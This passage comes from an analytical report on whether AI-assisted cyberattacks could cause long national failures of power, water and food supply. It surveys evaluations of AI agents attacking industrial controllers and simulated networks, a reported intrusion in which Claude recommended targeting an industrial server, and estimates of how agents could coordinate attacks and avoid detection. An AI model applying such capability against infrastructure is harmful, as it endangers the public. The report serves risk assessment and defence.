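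It is hard to know how much difference AI made. The attackers relied on known flaws and on free software that engineers already use to communicate with these controllers, so a competent programmer could have written similar scripts without AI. The agencies did not explain how they knew that AI had written the attackers' scripts. Still, Mueller told Axios that attackers used to have to buy a device or study its technical manuals before they could attack it. If AI can do much of that studying, it saves attackers real work, but mostly in learning about the equipment. A manual describes how a controller works, but not which pump it runs in a particular town or how long the town's tank will last.

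Axios also noted that the devices in the August warning had played a key role in the July water attacks. This overlap makes it plausible that the July attackers used AI-written scripts, but it does not show that they did, since people can attack the same devices without AI.

In the January intrusion at the Mexican water utility, in Monterrey, the intruders used Claude for most of the technical work, according to Claw Times. Without being told to look for industrial systems, Claude identified a server used to monitor and control industrial equipment, classified it as a valuable target and recommended attacking it, as TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* describes. Claude then researched the system and made two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed.

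This supports Dragos's worry that AI could lead ordinary hackers from office networks to industrial equipment they would otherwise have overlooked. But a login screen stopped the attack before Claude had to show any understanding of pumps or pressure, so we can't tell from this case whether it had the engineering knowledge to stop the water. The case also suggests that basic protection can still stop an attacker who uses AI.

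### Plans and simulated substations

Researchers can test engineering skill directly, without waiting for an attacker to reveal it. The most widely reported results come from Frenos, which sells security products for industrial systems. It ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, gives these success rates:

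| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Oddly, three models that Frenos considered among the most capable did no better than a foreign model anyone can download. They may have been worse at the task or refused to do it more often. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Frenos did not name the models. Frenos benefits commercially from alarming results, but its co-founder Harry Thomas said that the researchers had used a fairly simple set-up and that better supporting software could have raised the scores.

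Even a 90 per cent success rate would not mean that nine in ten real attacks would work, because Frenos gave the models information about the targets that a real attacker would have to find. The models then had to put together the steps of an attack, and a good plan can still fail if the password is not the expected one or an operator notices and disconnects the controller. Stuxnet's makers presumably had a plan long before they finished testing it on their replica.

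In *CritBench*, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) set five models 81 tasks involving substation equipment. The models mostly did well at reading configuration files and recorded network traffic. They did much worse when they had to make changes to a live simulated device, such as opening a circuit breaker, with only general-purpose tools. GPT-5.1, the best of them, succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, about 26 per cent.

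The researchers then gave the models software tools designed for substations. GPT-5.1's success rate on the live tasks rose to 98 per cent and Qwen3.5's to 82 per cent. So a tool written by an expert can make up for much of a weaker model's lack of skill. The expert only has to write the tool once, and attackers could then share it. Access to such tools could matter more than small differences between models.

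But in these tests, a model only had to change the state of one simulated device to succeed. Opening one breaker might not cut off any customers if electricity could reach them by another route. Across the five models, success rates were also low on some of the tasks with the greatest potential impact, such as interfering with protective equipment.

### From a changed setting to a physical effect

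Zhou and colleagues came closest to measuring what Stuxnet's makers had to achieve. They connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated industrial processes and told AI agents to cause a harmful physical condition and keep it going. The agents already had network access to the controller. They received a description of the process, but had to work out for themselves how to communicate with the controller and which of its values mattered. Five models made 240 attempts between them, which ended as follows:

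| How far the agent got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Never obtained valid data from the controller | 98 |
| Obtained data, but changed nothing that affected the process | 5 |
| Changed something that affected the process, but did not achieve the lasting effect | 62 |
| Achieved the lasting effect | 75 |

The agents succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts overall, and at least one agent succeeded with every combination of controller and process. The attempts took 118 hours of controller time in total, or about half an hour each. That is much faster than the years it took to develop Stuxnet, though the task was also far easier.

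The 62 near misses show that access to a controller is not enough. In these cases, agents changed a setting that affected the process but failed to produce the result they were aiming for. Among all agents that changed a relevant setting, 64 per cent of those that could see more of what the process was doing went on to succeed, compared with 44 per cent of those with a more limited view.

Stuxnet's makers used their replica for a similar purpose, to try something and watch what happened. The agents could do this freely on a simulator that the researchers reset between attempts. At a real waterworks, an intruder might be able to follow the process on the operators' screens, but the operators would be watching too. A failed experiment could set off an alarm or trip a safety system, and the intruder might not get another chance.

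The simulated processes were also simpler than real ones, and the test had no staff who could switch to manual control. In Braham, staff ended the outage. The 31 per cent is best read as the success rate of an agent that has already got in and nobody is trying to stop.

### Getting in, with nobody defending

Reaching the controller is a separate problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

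Until spring 2026, no model had completed Cooling Tower. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both failed in the office network that leads to the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI therefore cautioned that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology (OT).

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed only The Last Ones, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But attackers don't need a high success rate if they have many targets. If the true rate were 30 per cent, an attacker who tried ten similar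 and equally undefended networks would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one.

These results probably understate what the best models can do now. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all of the shorter network attack simulations run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 94 per cent of them.

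The ranges are easier than many real networks in other ways. The agent starts with access to the network, so it does not have to get past the outer defences. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the ranges also lack active defenders and defensive software, and an agent is not penalised for setting off alerts. At a large electricity company, an alert might lead the security team to cut off the intruder within minutes. A small waterworks may have no security team, so a test without defenders is closer to real conditions there.

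Irregular's results suggest that avoiding detection is one of the AI skills that have improved least. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor. Irregular thought Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also called for tests with active defenders, and AISI plans to add them. RAND noticed that one AI model used the progress a different model had already made against the same target, which saved it time and money. A utility that only partly cleans up after an intrusion might therefore make the next one easier.

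### How long the best models stay out of reach

The companies that own the most capable models can monitor how people use them and ban those who misuse them. These safeguards don't work for open-weight models. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The gap between open and closed models depended on the test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched a closed model four months older, but on the long simulated attacks it only matched one nearly seven months older. A full attempt at one of these attacks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the two Claude models it matched. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable, cost $1.19 per attempt.

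If the same lag applied to the Cooling Tower result from May, an open-weight model could match it between September and December 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps that open-weight developers might not repeat so quickly. In Frenos's tests, which Sabin reported in October, the best open-weight model was still far behind the top three. But even a one-year lag would be short compared with the ten to fifteen years that a water company's controllers last.

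### How much of the gap has closed

AI has closed most of the gap at the beginning of an attack, and less of it at each later stage:

| What the attacker has to do | What the evidence shows | Has AI closed the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Find exposed controllers and write code for them | Attackers already do this with AI's help | Mostly |
| Get from an office network to the controls | 3 successes in 10 in an undefended simulation; failure in Monterrey | Partly |
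| Produce a lasting physical effect | 75 successes in 240 on simulated processes | Partly |
| Avoid alert defenders | About half of Irregular's evasion tests, but no success against hardened targets | Not much |
| Overcome the safety systems of a real plant | The tests used simulations | Untested |
| Keep many sites out of action for days | Each test covered one site at a time | Untested |

AI lets criminals and activists attempt attacks that once required a specialist, and many small utilities are so poorly protected that these attempts may succeed. For states that already had specialists, AI mainly saves time.

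Stuxnet's makers learned from a replica how one particular plant would behave, and AI has not yet replaced that knowledge. But replicas may be getting easier to build. Zhou and colleagues needed only commercial controllers and simulated processes for theirs, and their agents could practise on it without risk of being caught. To replicate a real utility, an attacker would need accurate information about its equipment and how it was connected.

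Some attackers are already collecting this kind of information. Dragos reported in February that a hacking group it calls Kamacite spent 2025 systematically mapping control loops across American infrastructure (Process Online, *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact*, 2026). With a good enough map, an AI agent could do much of its trial and error in a simulation before attacking the real plant.

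## Whether an attack could black out a large region for a week or more

Even a well-rehearsed attack on one power station would leave most of the grid running. To black out a large region, attackers would have to make the failure spread. To keep the power off for a week, they would also have to obstruct the restart or destroy equipment that takes months to replace. In past accidents, failures have spread across a region within minutes, but power has usually come back within a day or two.

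### How a blackout spreads

Electricity flows along every available path between power stations and customers. When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying shifts at once to the remaining lines. A healthy grid has enough spare capacity to carry the extra power, but on a strained grid the added current can overheat other lines and lower the voltage.

Protective relays measure current and voltage on a line. If a relay detects a short circuit, it opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the line before the current can destroy equipment. Generators have similar protection, because a large swing in frequency can break their turbines' blades.

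But a relay can't always tell a short circuit from an overload. Paul Stockton (2026), in *Weathering the Storm*, a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, quotes the official investigators of the 2003 North American blackout on this point. Common relays look for high current and low voltage, which occur in both cases, so they may disconnect lines that have nothing wrong with them. A cascading blackout then develops roughly like this:

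1. A few lines or generators disconnect, for whatever reason.
2. Their power shifts to other lines, and voltage and frequency start to swing.
3. Relays on healthy lines mistake the overload for a short circuit and disconnect them too.
4. The grid breaks into separate islands, some with too little generation and some with too much.
5. Generators disconnect to protect themselves, and any island that can't balance its supply and demand goes dark.

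Load shedding can stop a blackout early, before it spreads. In Britain in 2019, two generators shut down at almost the same time and about one million people lost power, but their power was back after two hours, according to UK Construction Media's *Power outtage trivial compared to directed cyberattack*.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 was far larger, cutting off power to about 50 million people in the American Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario. It began when transmission lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. This should have been a minor problem, but the control room's alarm system had failed and a program that estimates the condition of the grid had received inaccurate data, so the operators did not realise how close the grid was to collapse.

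The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed on 28 April 2025 after voltage rose too high, leaving roughly 55 million people without power. Grids control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment instead of doing useful work. Power stations are supposed to absorb the surplus when voltage rises, but some conventional ones did not absorb enough. Generators then disconnected to avoid damage, which strained the grid and caused more disconnections. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to make up for missing generation, worked as designed but could not prevent the collapse because it does not lower high voltage and can even raise it.

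People still argue about who was to blame. Juliet Phillips of the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, quoted in Industrial News' *After Iberia’s blackout, the race to build fault-resilient infrastructure is on*, blamed nine conventional power plants. Stockton notes that solar plants also disconnected when staying on could have helped. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical review by the American research institute EPRI, assigns no blame. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored it.

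In both the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, several things had to go wrong on the same day. Accidents rarely coincide like this, which is one reason large cascades are uncommon. Subramaniam Rajkumar, a grid researcher at Delft University of Technology, points out that cyberattacks don't depend on coincidence, because attackers can cause failures in several places at once.

### Bringing the power back

Engineers prefer to restore a blacked-out region from the outside in, using power from neighbouring areas that are still running. They could do this after the 2003 blackout because much of the eastern grid had survived. Many customers had electricity again within hours, though more than two million in Michigan waited over 48 hours.

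If a whole grid is down, engineers have to restart it without outside electricity, which is called a black start. They begin with a power station that can start on its own, often a hydroelectric plant or a small diesel generator, and send its power along an isolated line to start a larger station. They then reconnect customers in small groups, so that consumption keeps pace with generation, and add more stations. Engineers elsewhere may be restoring other separate sections of the grid, called islands, in the same way. Before joining two islands, engineers have to match their frequency and voltage closely.

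Newly restarted sections of a grid, called islands, are fragile because they have little spinning mass to steady them. A sudden change in demand can make the generators disconnect, forcing engineers to start again. In 2025, Spanish operators repeatedly failed to connect some important islands to each other. Even so, Spain and Portugal restored their transmission networks within about 16 hours, with help from France and Morocco.

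American utilities have never used a black start to restore power in the continental United States. They came closest in Texas in February 2021, when load shedding prevented a total collapse. Bill Magness, who ran the Texas grid at the time, said full restoration after a collapse could have taken weeks. Stockton infers that the eastern and western grids would need many more weeks, because they are much larger.

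Texas may be a poor guide to other blackouts. Severe cold had disabled gas wells, pipelines and power stations, so many generators could not have run even if engineers had been able to restart the grid. Magness also had a reason to stress the danger he had avoided, since it justified cutting off millions of people. A larger grid need not take proportionately longer to restart, because separate teams can restart separate areas at the same time, as they did in Spain. Spain is only partly reassuring, though, because nobody was attacking the engineers' computers while they worked.

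### Damaged transformers

Relays widen a cascading blackout by disconnecting equipment, but they also keep it short, because the disconnected generators and transformers are usually undamaged and engineers can switch them back on. Engineers could not do this with large transformers that attackers had destroyed.

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers. Manufacturers typically build the largest ones to order, and Stockton cites the US Department of Energy as saying that the wait is a year or longer. American utilities have schemes to share spares, which specialised railcars can move. But if attackers destroyed many transformers at once, Stockton thinks critical substations could be out of service for many weeks or even months.

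The whole region would not necessarily stay without power for that long. Engineers could route electricity around some of the missing transformers and ration the remaining supply, so customers might have power for part of each day.

It is not clear that hackers could do this much damage. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a tentative analysis posted on the forum LessWrong after a two-week research project, draws on past attacks to argue that lasting damage is much harder to cause than an interruption. Experts disagree about whether hackers could wreck generators in practice. But fear of damage could also prolong an outage, because operators who did not know what had gone wrong might hesitate to reconnect expensive equipment.

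Stockton worries more about drones. He argues that utilities have become good at finding and removing malicious software but are much less prepared for physical attacks. AI could make drone attacks harder to stop by letting drones fly without a radio link to a pilot. So the AI-assisted attack most likely to cause a very long blackout may be mainly physical.

### What attackers have managed so far

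On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at 30 Ukrainian substations. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of course notes, reports that 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* gives the same figure, but for people rather than customers.

A customer is usually a household or business with its own meter, so 225,000 customers could easily mean 500,000 people. On that basis, van der Merwe's $100 billion scenario is about 5,600 times as large as the Ukrainian outage in person-hours. Dividing by the 1.35 million customer-hours instead would give about 12,000, but it would mix people with customers. If the outages averaged three hours rather than six, the person-hours ratio would double to about 11,000. His own estimate of four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, is a fair summary.

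A year later, Russian hackers used malicious software to cut power in Kyiv automatically. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) reports that the attack affected a fifth of the city's population, which would be nearly 600,000 people. Crews closed the substation's breakers by hand, and the outage lasted little more than an hour. The attackers had also tried to make reconnection dangerous, but errors in their code prevented this. If it had worked, the outage might have lasted much longer.

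In 2022, early in Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried again to cause a blackout in Ukraine. Ukraine's cyber emergency team, Microsoft and the security company ESET stopped them hours before the attack was due to start. *The First Full-Scale Cyber War*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, estimates that the attack could have cut off power to more than two million people, and credits the defenders' success to lessons from 2016. The attempt on Polish energy sites in December 2025 also failed to cause a blackout.

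The two successful attacks caused much smaller blackouts than the accidents of 2003 and 2025. The figures below are rough, and those for the real blackouts assume that nearly everyone was without power for as long as the areas where it returned last.

| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, 2016 | 600,000 | 75 minutes | 750,000 |
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | 500,000 | 6 hours | 3 million |
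| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million | 16 hours | 880 million |
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | 2 days | 2.4 billion |
| Van der Merwe's scenario | 100 million | 7 days | 16.8 billion |

The largest accident was about one-seventh the size of the $100 billion scenario, while every attack so far has been less than 1/5,000 its size. This is reassuring about what attackers have been able to do so far, but less reassuring about the grid, which can fail on a very large scale by accident.

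The United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid up to March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). Even modelled attacks are often modest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a state cuts off power to about one million American customers, which does billions of dollars of damage but doesn't make retaliation certain. If those customers represented 2.5 million people, the outage would have to last 280 days to match van der Merwe's total.

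Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid since 2022 also suggest that hacking alone is a poor way to cause long blackouts. Russia has some of the world's most experienced grid hackers, but it has relied mainly on missiles and drones to cut off Ukrainians' electricity.

### A $100 billion blackout

In his study for GovAI, van der Merwe argues that the main limit on attackers is their capacity to combine different kinds of expertise and coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither of his two routes to a $100 billion blackout, physical damage and a sustained cascade, has a single technical bottleneck.

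Stockton seems to disagree. He argues that if China could trigger a cascading blackout, it would not need to coordinate attacks on many individual sites, because the failure would spread through the grid. He notes that dozens of Chinese researchers have published studies of how failures spread through the American grid, though he accepts that some present their work as defensive.

Stockton and van der Merwe disagree less than they seem to. Stockton is probably right that an attacker could start a cascade from relatively few places if the grid were already strained, since accidents have done so. But the blackout in van der Merwe's scenario lasts a week, and to sustain it the attacker would have to keep interfering with engineers in many places after the collapse. Stockton's worst case also assumes that attackers disrupt the restoration for weeks.

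The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers existing security measures unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker, because many utilities lack the tools to detect one. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, nevertheless calls an attack on this scale "extremely difficult". Both can be right, because getting into one utility is much easier than disabling a large region.

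Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason to build expensive safeguards specifically against it. An AI system that could help unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably create more serious risks in other areas, so developers would need strong safeguards anyway. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside active conflicts, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them.

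He considers attacks that do $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier, and suggests that this figure may be a more useful threshold for deciding when an AI system needs extra safeguards. At the same cost per person-hour, $10 billion corresponds to 1.68 billion person-hours, or about 70 million people without power for a day. That is between the totals for the 2025 and 2003 blackouts. An attacker might therefore reach $10 billion by triggering one large cascade at a bad moment, without destroying anything or delaying repairs. The real cost could be quite different, because a blackout's second day may do more harm than its first.

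Centrii's estimate for Texas is in the same range. The company, which assesses cyber risks for energy companies and so benefits from concern about them, modelled a coordinated attack on the batteries that support the state's grid. It estimated that the attack could affect 30 million people and do $12 billion to $65 billion of damage, Batteries International reported. At van der Merwe's cost per person-hour, everyone affected would have to lose power for about three days to reach the low figure and two weeks to reach the high one. The high figure would therefore require either a very slow recovery or a much higher cost per person-hour.

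### Whether AI agents could do the coordinating

If coordination is the main obstacle, many AI agents working together might overcome it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicted that AI could coordinate simultaneous attacks on many targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) still described AI as automating parts of cyberattacks but unable to carry them out autonomously. That soon became out of date, at least in simulation, when AI completed AISI's test attack on an undefended industrial system from beginning to end.

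OpenAI's agents also showed in July that hundreds of agents can divide up an attack without a human manager. But they were attacking one company, and they mainly needed to know how to break into computers. Agents attacking a grid would have to understand how power moves through it, learn the equipment at each site and keep their access secret until every site was ready. Preparing every site without being noticed is harder than coordinating the timing, which software could easily handle.

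Suppose the attackers needed to disable 50 sites and their agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests of simulated processes. They would have to try about 160 sites and would fail at about 110 of them. If each failure had only a 1 per cent chance of leading to an industry-wide warning, the chance of at least one warning would be about two in three. The agents could reduce this risk by making all their attempts within the same half-hour, but they would first need access to every site, which could take months.

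Attackers benefit less from having many agents once the power is out. Staff can disconnect their control systems from outside networks and operate breakers by hand, as Ukrainian crews did. Phone towers start to run out of backup power within a day or two, so a long blackout would also cut many of the connections that remote agents use to reach their targets. Attackers could leave behind software that works without a connection, but it could not easily adapt to the engineers' response.

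AI agents therefore look more useful for starting a large blackout than for prolonging it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 80* warns that AI capable of a complete attack on critical infrastructure could be a "superweapon" comparable with nuclear weapons. For the electricity grid, this comparison holds only if the outage lasts, and agents alone do not seem able to guarantee that. A state could come much closer to guaranteeing a lasting outage by combining agents with human specialists, access it has already gained and physical attacks on transformers.

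### Why Lloyd's estimate was higher

In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which hackers blacked out 15 American states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. Fortune (2015) reported that a version lasting about four days would cost $243 billion. In a more severe version, the hackers disabled twice as many generators and the cost rose to $1 trillion, or about 6 per cent of American GDP. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* put the possible insurance claims at more than $70 billion.

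The Lloyd's scenario, a four-day blackout for 93 million people, comes to about 8.9 billion person-hours without power. That is roughly half van der Merwe's total, but the estimated damage is more than twice as high because each person-hour costs about $27, compared with $6 in his scenario.

The two estimates may differ mostly because they count different losses. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* describes a middle version of the Lloyd's scenario, in which half the power is back within three days and 90 per cent within 21. If the power returned at a steady rate between those dates, the first three weeks would total about 17 billion person-hours without power, almost exactly van der Merwe's figure. Direct losses to businesses and households were $130 billion, and the rest of the $544 billion total came from five years of wider effects on the economy. If van der Merwe's $100 billion consists mainly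 of direct losses, the two estimates are quite close.

The Lloyd's scenario also rests on strong assumptions about the attack. In it, malicious software damages 50 generators, which supply a tenth of the region's capacity, and their loss brings down the whole regional grid. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the hackers need to succeed with only 10 per cent of the generators they target, which implies that they would have to target about 500, well within van der Merwe's "dozens to hundreds".

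Recovery time is the most important assumption. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* describes it as very plausible that operators could restore generation within 24 hours, using reserves and undamaged equipment, and says that losing the generators would be unlikely to cause a total collapse unless demand was high and reserves were low. If all 93 million people had power again after a day, the outage would total 2.2 billion person-hours and cost about $13 billion at van der Merwe's rate. The same attack could therefore cost around $10 billion or around $100 billion, depending on how quickly engineers repaired the grid.

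In *Securing the Grid*, Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar of Carnegie Mellon University argue that experts across the field disagree about the most pressing threats to the grid because they model those threats inconsistently.

### A fragmented grid with shared equipment

The people Axios interviewed expected an attack on the American grid to stay regional because thousands of companies run it. This division makes hacking harder, since an intruder usually has to break into each company's network separately.

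But an electrical disturbance can spread from one company's area to another. Utilities in the eastern United States share one synchronised grid, so a sudden loss of generation in one company's area affects the frequency across the whole grid. The borders between the three American grids contain disturbances much better than company boundaries do. A collapse confined to Texas could affect about 30 million people, who would have to go without power for more than three weeks to match van der Merwe's total.

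Stockton proposes creating more such borders by dividing the three grids into large, planned islands, each with its own power stations. This would happen if a cascade seemed unavoidable or the president believed that a major attack was coming. The islands would be much more stable than those that form during a collapse. But some, such as California, would not have enough generation for all their customers, and a false alarm could lead the government to cause the outages it was trying to prevent.

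Shared equipment could let one attacker affect many companies at once. In an industry survey that Stockton cites, more than 85 per cent of utilities relied on inverters made by companies with links to the Chinese government and military. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid, and their makers can often access them remotely. Stockton had already warned, in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Surfing the Wave* (2025), that changes in how America generates, stores and controls electricity were creating "dire cyber vulnerabilities". The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) likewise describes many more possible points of entry for attackers as generation moves from a few big power stations to many small devices.

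On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment and software that could enable sabotage, according to Rankiteo's *Siemens and OpenAI*. A NERC standard due to take effect on 1 October should also help, by requiring many solar plants and batteries to stay connected during disturbances that would previously have made them switch off.

The survey does not show that anyone has tampered with the inverters, and companies that use the same brand may configure it differently. Still, shared equipment considerably weakens the argument from fragmentation. A hostile state with influence over a manufacturer might need only one way in to reach devices at hundreds of companies, so it would need much less of the coordination that van der Merwe considers the main obstacle to starting a blackout.

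An attack on solar and battery inverters would do less to prolong a blackout than to cause one. Once engineers knew which inverters were responsible, they could disconnect them and restart the grid with other power stations. They might have to ration electricity, especially where solar panels and batteries supply much of it. If the attack had permanently disabled the inverters, utilities would have to replace many of them, possibly with new ones from the same manufacturers.

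## Whether water, food or internet access could fail across a country

Solar inverters are one example of equipment that many organisations buy from the same few manufacturers. Water utilities use the same models of controller, supermarkets use the same refrigeration systems, and internet providers give their customers the same routers. A weakness in one product can therefore disrupt many otherwise unrelated places. In October 2026 hackers exploited such a weakness to spoil food in shops across France, though the shops were restocking two days later.

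### Water

Taps would run dry across a country only if thousands of treatment works and pumping stations stopped at about the same time and stayed off until storage tanks emptied. Failures don't spread from town to town through water pipes the way they do through power lines, so an attacker would have to disrupt each utility separately.

The United States has about 45,000 small water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, 4,500 medium-sized systems and 450 large ones, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky. A hundred small systems serve at most 330,000 people. The large and medium-sized systems serve most Americans, so the country is less protected than the total of about 50,000 systems suggests. EPA defines large systems as those serving more than 100,000 people, so stopping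 the 450 large ones would affect at least 45 million people.

Many American water utilities have poor security. In May 2024 EPA reported that over 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal security requirements, according to Hammer. Some had never changed their equipment's default passwords, some shared one login among all staff, and some had left former employees' accounts open. Kramer and colleagues write that about 80 per cent of water systems in the country lack even basic protections. Neither figure measures how many utilities a hacker could shut down, because a utility can break the rules and still keep its pumps off the internet.

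The EPA tried to tighten security at water systems in 2023 by reinterpreting its existing rules, but withdrew the change after water industry opposition and court challenges. The agency can still require risk assessments and emergency plans. Many of the smallest systems, which are the least able to pay for security staff, fall outside its authority.

The attack near Aliquippa in November 2023 showed how attackers can reach separate utilities through a product they share. US agencies later counted at least 75 hacked controllers of the same make across the country, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems, and blamed a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff at Aliquippa could run the station by hand, but in County Mayo, Ireland, the same campaign left about 180 homes without water for two days.

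Muleshoe, the Texas town where a tank overflowed in January 2024, has about 5,000 people. Officials there unplugged the system and ran the plant manually. The authorities concluded that the hackers were testing the weaknesses of American infrastructure and had neither tried to taint the water nor asked for a ransom, according to ABC News' *Countries shore up digital defenses as tensions raise the threat of cyberwarfare*.

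Later that year, an attack on a Danish water utility burst some of its pipes. Denmark's intelligence service blamed Russia, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber security team. Repairing burst pipes takes longer than restarting a stopped pump, but a crew with only a few pipes to fix can usually finish within hours or days.

The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 reached many more places, but a hundred victims are only 0.2 per cent of the country's systems. To cause a long national failure, hackers would have to break equipment at hundreds of large utilities, or break in again whenever staff reconnected the controls. A state would be best able to prepare for that. By early 2024, Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks, including water networks, for at least five years, according to official warnings that Hammer reviewed. That access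 could give them a head start at many utilities, though it doesn't prove they could stop the pumps.

A water supply can lose pressure or become contaminated. People notice quickly when the pressure drops, and the utility can restore it by restarting the pumps, though a boil-water notice may last another day or more while the utility tests for bacteria. Contaminated water might look normal and keep flowing, and boiling would not remove a chemical contaminant.

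To contaminate a town's water, an attacker would have to change how the plant treats it without instruments, laboratory tests or staff catching the change. Hammer found no American case of this and rejects the idea that hackers could poison tap water by overdosing a sewage works with disinfectant. Treated wastewater normally goes into a river, and towns that reuse it for drinking fully treat it again first.

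A national loss of water is more likely to start with the electricity grid than with the water utilities themselves. Every utility needs electricity, so a long blackout could stop thousands of them without anyone having to break into each one. The widest recent loss of water in the United States happened without an attack, in Texas in February 2021, when power cuts and frozen pipes disrupted the supply of about 14 million people, nearly half the state.

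### Supermarket refrigeration

A country would run short of food if most of its shops had no food, or could not sell what they had, for longer than people's supplies at home lasted. The French attack fell far short of that, but it hit hundreds of shops in one night.

The overheating lasted about six hours, early on 12 October 2026. Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that it affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. But The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that the French agencies counted 700 commercial sites of all kinds, including butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. At least 15 fires broke out.

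Not every affected shop lost its food. The retailer Coopérative U said that the attack affected 80 of its 2,000 shops but that most of them prevented any disruption to refrigeration, according to KSL's *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*. Intermarché reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a single day, with about 300 shops affected across its own chain and its sister chain Netto. Even a loss of €20 million would be about €67,000 per shop. The total is uncertain, because one supermarket owner thought the losses of the whole country, not just one chain, might be in the tens of millions.

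Some display cases were still out of service the day after the attack. A day later, shops were restocking, as Leicester and Corder (2026) reported in *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing as stores scramble*. Roland Lescure, the finance minister, told parliament there was no risk to France's food supplies. He was right about this attack, because more than nine in ten supermarkets were unaffected and the distribution system could resupply the rest. The shops' tins and dry goods also did not need refrigeration.

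The hackers did not need an advanced technique. Kevin Tellier of the security firm Synacktiv said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this", according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cyber security agency, told senators on 21 October that the shops had lacked basic protections, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. Since 2014, his agency had advised against connecting industrial equipment directly to the internet, but it cannot make supermarkets comply.

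AI's role was unclear when the attack was first reported. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, suggested that an AI company's experiment might have caused it. He compared the attack with OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department's website the month before, according to Rediff's *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets*.

That theory became much less likely on 9 November, when France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. French officials cited the computers used in the attack, its similarity to the unit's other hacks, and traces of Farsi. They also said the unit had operated under the name CyberAv3ngers, which the Aliquippa hackers had used three years earlier. Iran routinely denies carrying out such attacks.

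Iranian hackers could still have used AI, but Strubel's explanation suggests that they didn't need it. In early November, Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* noted that investigators had not said whether AI played any part.

### Why separate shops failed together

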